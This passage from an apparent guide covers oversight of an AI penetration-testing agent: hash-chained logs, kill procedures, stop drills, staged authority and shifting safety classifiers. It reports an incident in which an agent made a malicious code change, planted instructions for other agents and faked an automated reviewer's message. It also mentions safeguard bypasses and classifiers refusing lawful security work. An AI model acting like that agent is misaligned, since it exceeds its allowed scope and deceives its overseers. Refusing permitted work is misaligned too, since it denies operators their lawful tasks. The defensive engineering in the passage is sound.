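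h_i = H(r_i followed by h_(i−1)).

Here r_i is record number i and H is the hash function. If somebody changes record 400 to hide a connection to the partner bank, its stored hash no longer matches its text. If they update that hash, the stored hash for record 401 no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old one.

An attacker who can write to the whole file can get around this by recalculating every hash from record 400 to the end. The new chain is consistent, so nothing in the file shows that it replaced another. The company therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere the attacker cannot change it, such as write-once storage that another team controls, or an outside service that timestamps and signs it.

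If the harness sends out the latest hash every ten minutes, an attacker who takes control at 2:07 a.m. cannot secretly change anything that the 2:00 a.m. hash covers, but could still secretly change records from the last seven minutes. During risky actions, the harness could send the hash after every record.

The outside copy also reveals whether records are missing from the end of the log. If somebody deletes the last 50 records, the remaining chain is still consistent, so the checking program needs a separate record of where the log ended. *From Capability to Assurance*, however, lists a shortened log among the changes that a test should detect without outside storage.

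A hash chain shows whether records have changed since the harness wrote them, but not whether they were accurate or complete. A request that bypassed the mediator may be missing from the log entirely. The company should therefore compare the log with the firewall's own records each morning and explain any connection that appears only in the firewall's records.

Each record should contain the time, the proposed action, the target, the mediator's decision, the tool, the result and fingerprints of the receipt and the token. It should not contain passwords, because they would make the log a target for theft.

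### How to stop the agent

The stop procedure has to work without the model's cooperation. At the payments company, one command from the monitor or any engineer on duty could start it:

1. Revoke the keys. The broker stops signing in for the agent, and the issuer cancels the agent's tokens.
2. Cut the network. Some servers accept a cancelled token until it expires, so the firewall also blocks all traffic to and from the test machine.
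3. End the processes. The stop program first pauses the machine and copies its memory, which would otherwise disappear. Engineers then end any sessions, database queries or programs that the agent started on other servers.
4. Preserve the evidence. The company copies the disk, the logs and the latest stored hash. It also has to suspend the harness's normal clean-up, which would erase the test machine after the run.
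5. Remove what the agent left behind. Engineers work through the log and delete accounts, files and scheduled tasks, after saving a copy of each.
6. Notify those affected. Each person or organisation needs to know what the agent did, when, from which address, and what to check.

The fifth step can reach far beyond the company's own systems. According to Willison's account of AISI's technical report, the most serious run lasted about 34.5 hours. Besides the malicious code change and the emails, the agent left a planted instruction for other agents, five file transfers and a fake message from an automated reviewer. AISI's staff worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the code, to remove what the agent left there and notify the users it had dealt with.

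AISI's staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. They stopped that test and all related ones, isolated the machines, and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations, except one that it had still not reached by 30 July. An operator can avoid part of that delay by keeping a current security contact for each neighbouring organisation.

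### A timed drill

A stop procedure that nobody has tried may fail when the company needs it. The payments company could use the real harness for a drill and have it send a harmless request to the recording server. One such drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00:00 a.m. | A planted command on the test machine tries to contact the recording server, and the firewall blocks it |
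| 2:00:05 | The stop program cancels the keys and cuts the machine's network |
| 2:00:30 | The program pauses the machine with its memory intact |
| 2:04 | The duty engineer answers the phone |
| 2:11 | The cancelled key stops working on the last two of the twelve refunds servers |
| 2:25 | The engineer has saved the memory and disk, and ends the processes |
| 2:50 | The engineer has removed a test account and an uploaded file |
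| 3:20 | A colleague playing the bank's security contact has received a full notification |

At 10 requests a second, the agent could have sent 50 requests before its network access was cut. If the company had relied on the engineer instead, the agent could have sent 2,400 before anyone answered the phone.

The drill also showed that two servers accepted the key for 11 minutes after cancellation, because they checked its expiry time but did not check with the issuer that it was still valid. The agent's own machine could not use the key during that time because its network connection had been cut. But a thief who had copied both the key and the machine's private key could have used them from elsewhere on the network, so the company should fix those servers.

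The company should repeat the drill with the automatic stop switched off, so that the engineer has to cut the network by hand. An automatic stop can fail, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Other drills can remove the log, make the first engineer unavailable, or leave a slow query running on a database. A drill fails if any step exceeds the time limit the company set beforehand, and the agent then stays off live systems until the company has fixed the cause.

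### From observation to wider authority

Passing the tests does not justify giving the agent its full authority at once. The payments company could extend it in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | Read existing scan results and propose tests, none of which run | All tests of the harness pass, and engineers can explain every out-of-scope proposal |
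| 2. Isolated copy | Run permitted tests on invented data | 300 varied trials without a violation, and at least 90% of planted weaknesses found |
| 3. Supervised live tests | Send read-only requests to the twelve refunds servers while an engineer watches | 20 nights without a disrupted service, and a successful stop drill |
| 4. Unattended live tests | Run the allowed actions on all 390 hosts at night | Reviewers catch at least 80% of planted bad cases |
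| 5. Approved riskier steps | Use a discovered password or query a live database after approval | The owner renews the specification every 90 days |

The numbers are judgements, and a company with more fragile systems might want stricter ones. Most of the stages also require planted cases or a drill, because time without an incident is weak evidence by itself. After sixty nights without an incident, the chance of one could still be as high as about 5% a night, and the agent may not have met a hostile page or an impossible task in that time.

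Some events should reduce the agent's authority at once:

- If an out-of-scope action runs, the agent goes back to the first stage until engineers have found and fixed the cause.
- If the firewall blocks a request that the mediator missed, the agent returns to the isolated copy.
- If a stop drill fails, all live testing ends until a new drill succeeds.
- If the reviewers' catch rate falls below 80%, the agent loses the fifth stage.
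- If the model changes, the agent returns to the isolated copy and repeats the trials.

Permission also needs an expiry date, because the reasons for it may stop applying. AISI allowed open internet access by default when models were weaker, but now requires its staff to justify that access. At the payments company, the signed specification already expires after 90 days, and the owner could review the agent's stage on the same date.

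### When the model or its safeguards change

A provider can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model's name or the operator's code. While Noumi and colleagues were building their testing platform in 2026, a component that wrote adversarial prompts for authorised tests began to refuse work it had done the week before. The provider had changed its safety classifier without any change to the team's code.

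According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government applied export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

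For the payments company, the intended blocks matter more than the mistaken ones. Anthropic lists penetration testing and security assessments of payment systems among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. The classifiers also block many lower-risk requests, such as some scans of public systems, as a safety margin. If a company built its agent on Fable 5, the model could therefore refuse much of the company's lawful, well-documented work.

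A stricter filter can also make the refunds page suddenly seem safer if the harness records refusals as failed attacks. Noumi and colleagues recommend running a short set of known tests before each campaign to detect such changes.

The payments company could plant 20 weaknesses on the isolated copy and have the agent look for them every evening. Suppose it normally finds each one 90% of the time. If the company cancels the live run whenever the agent finds fewer than 15, it will cancel about four runs a year by chance. If a new filter reduces the detection rate to 60%, the check has an 87% chance of revealing the change on the first evening.

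The agent may also switch models partway through a run. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a Fable 5 request and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A second model then makes decisions in the same harness, and it is perhaps more or less likely to leave the scope. The company running the agent should log which model answered each request, and either test both models or stop the run when the switch occurs.

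Filters can also become less strict. Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to allow a wider range of harmless requests. If a provider did the same with a cybersecurity filter, the agent could finish more of its tests but could also carry out some harmful proposals that the filter used to stop. The company's earlier results would not show whether the mediator could handle those proposals unless engineers had sent them to the mediator directly.

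The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* says any score taken with these classifiers can change, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. Noumi and colleagues recommend using a dated version of the model and recording the provider's usage policy for each run. A dated version keeps the model fixed, but the provider may still change the filters around it, so the evening check remains necessary.

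After a change, the company can give the old and new versions the same trials and look at those where the results differ. *ANI-Gamut* plans to compare agent set-ups by replaying the same faults to each. Suppose that in nine trials only the new version proposed an out-of-scope action, and in one trial only the old version did. If the versions were equally likely to propose such actions, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the company should suspect that the new version is worse.

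If the old version is no longer available, a second provider can keep the agent running. Noumi and colleagues calculate that a provider suspended for 18 days once a year is available 95.1% of the time, and that adding a second with the same record would raise availability to 99.76%. They call the second figure optimistic because one government order could affect both providers. The company would also have to put the second model through the same trials in advance. If it has not, it should cancel live testing until those trials are complete, even if that means losing 18 nights.
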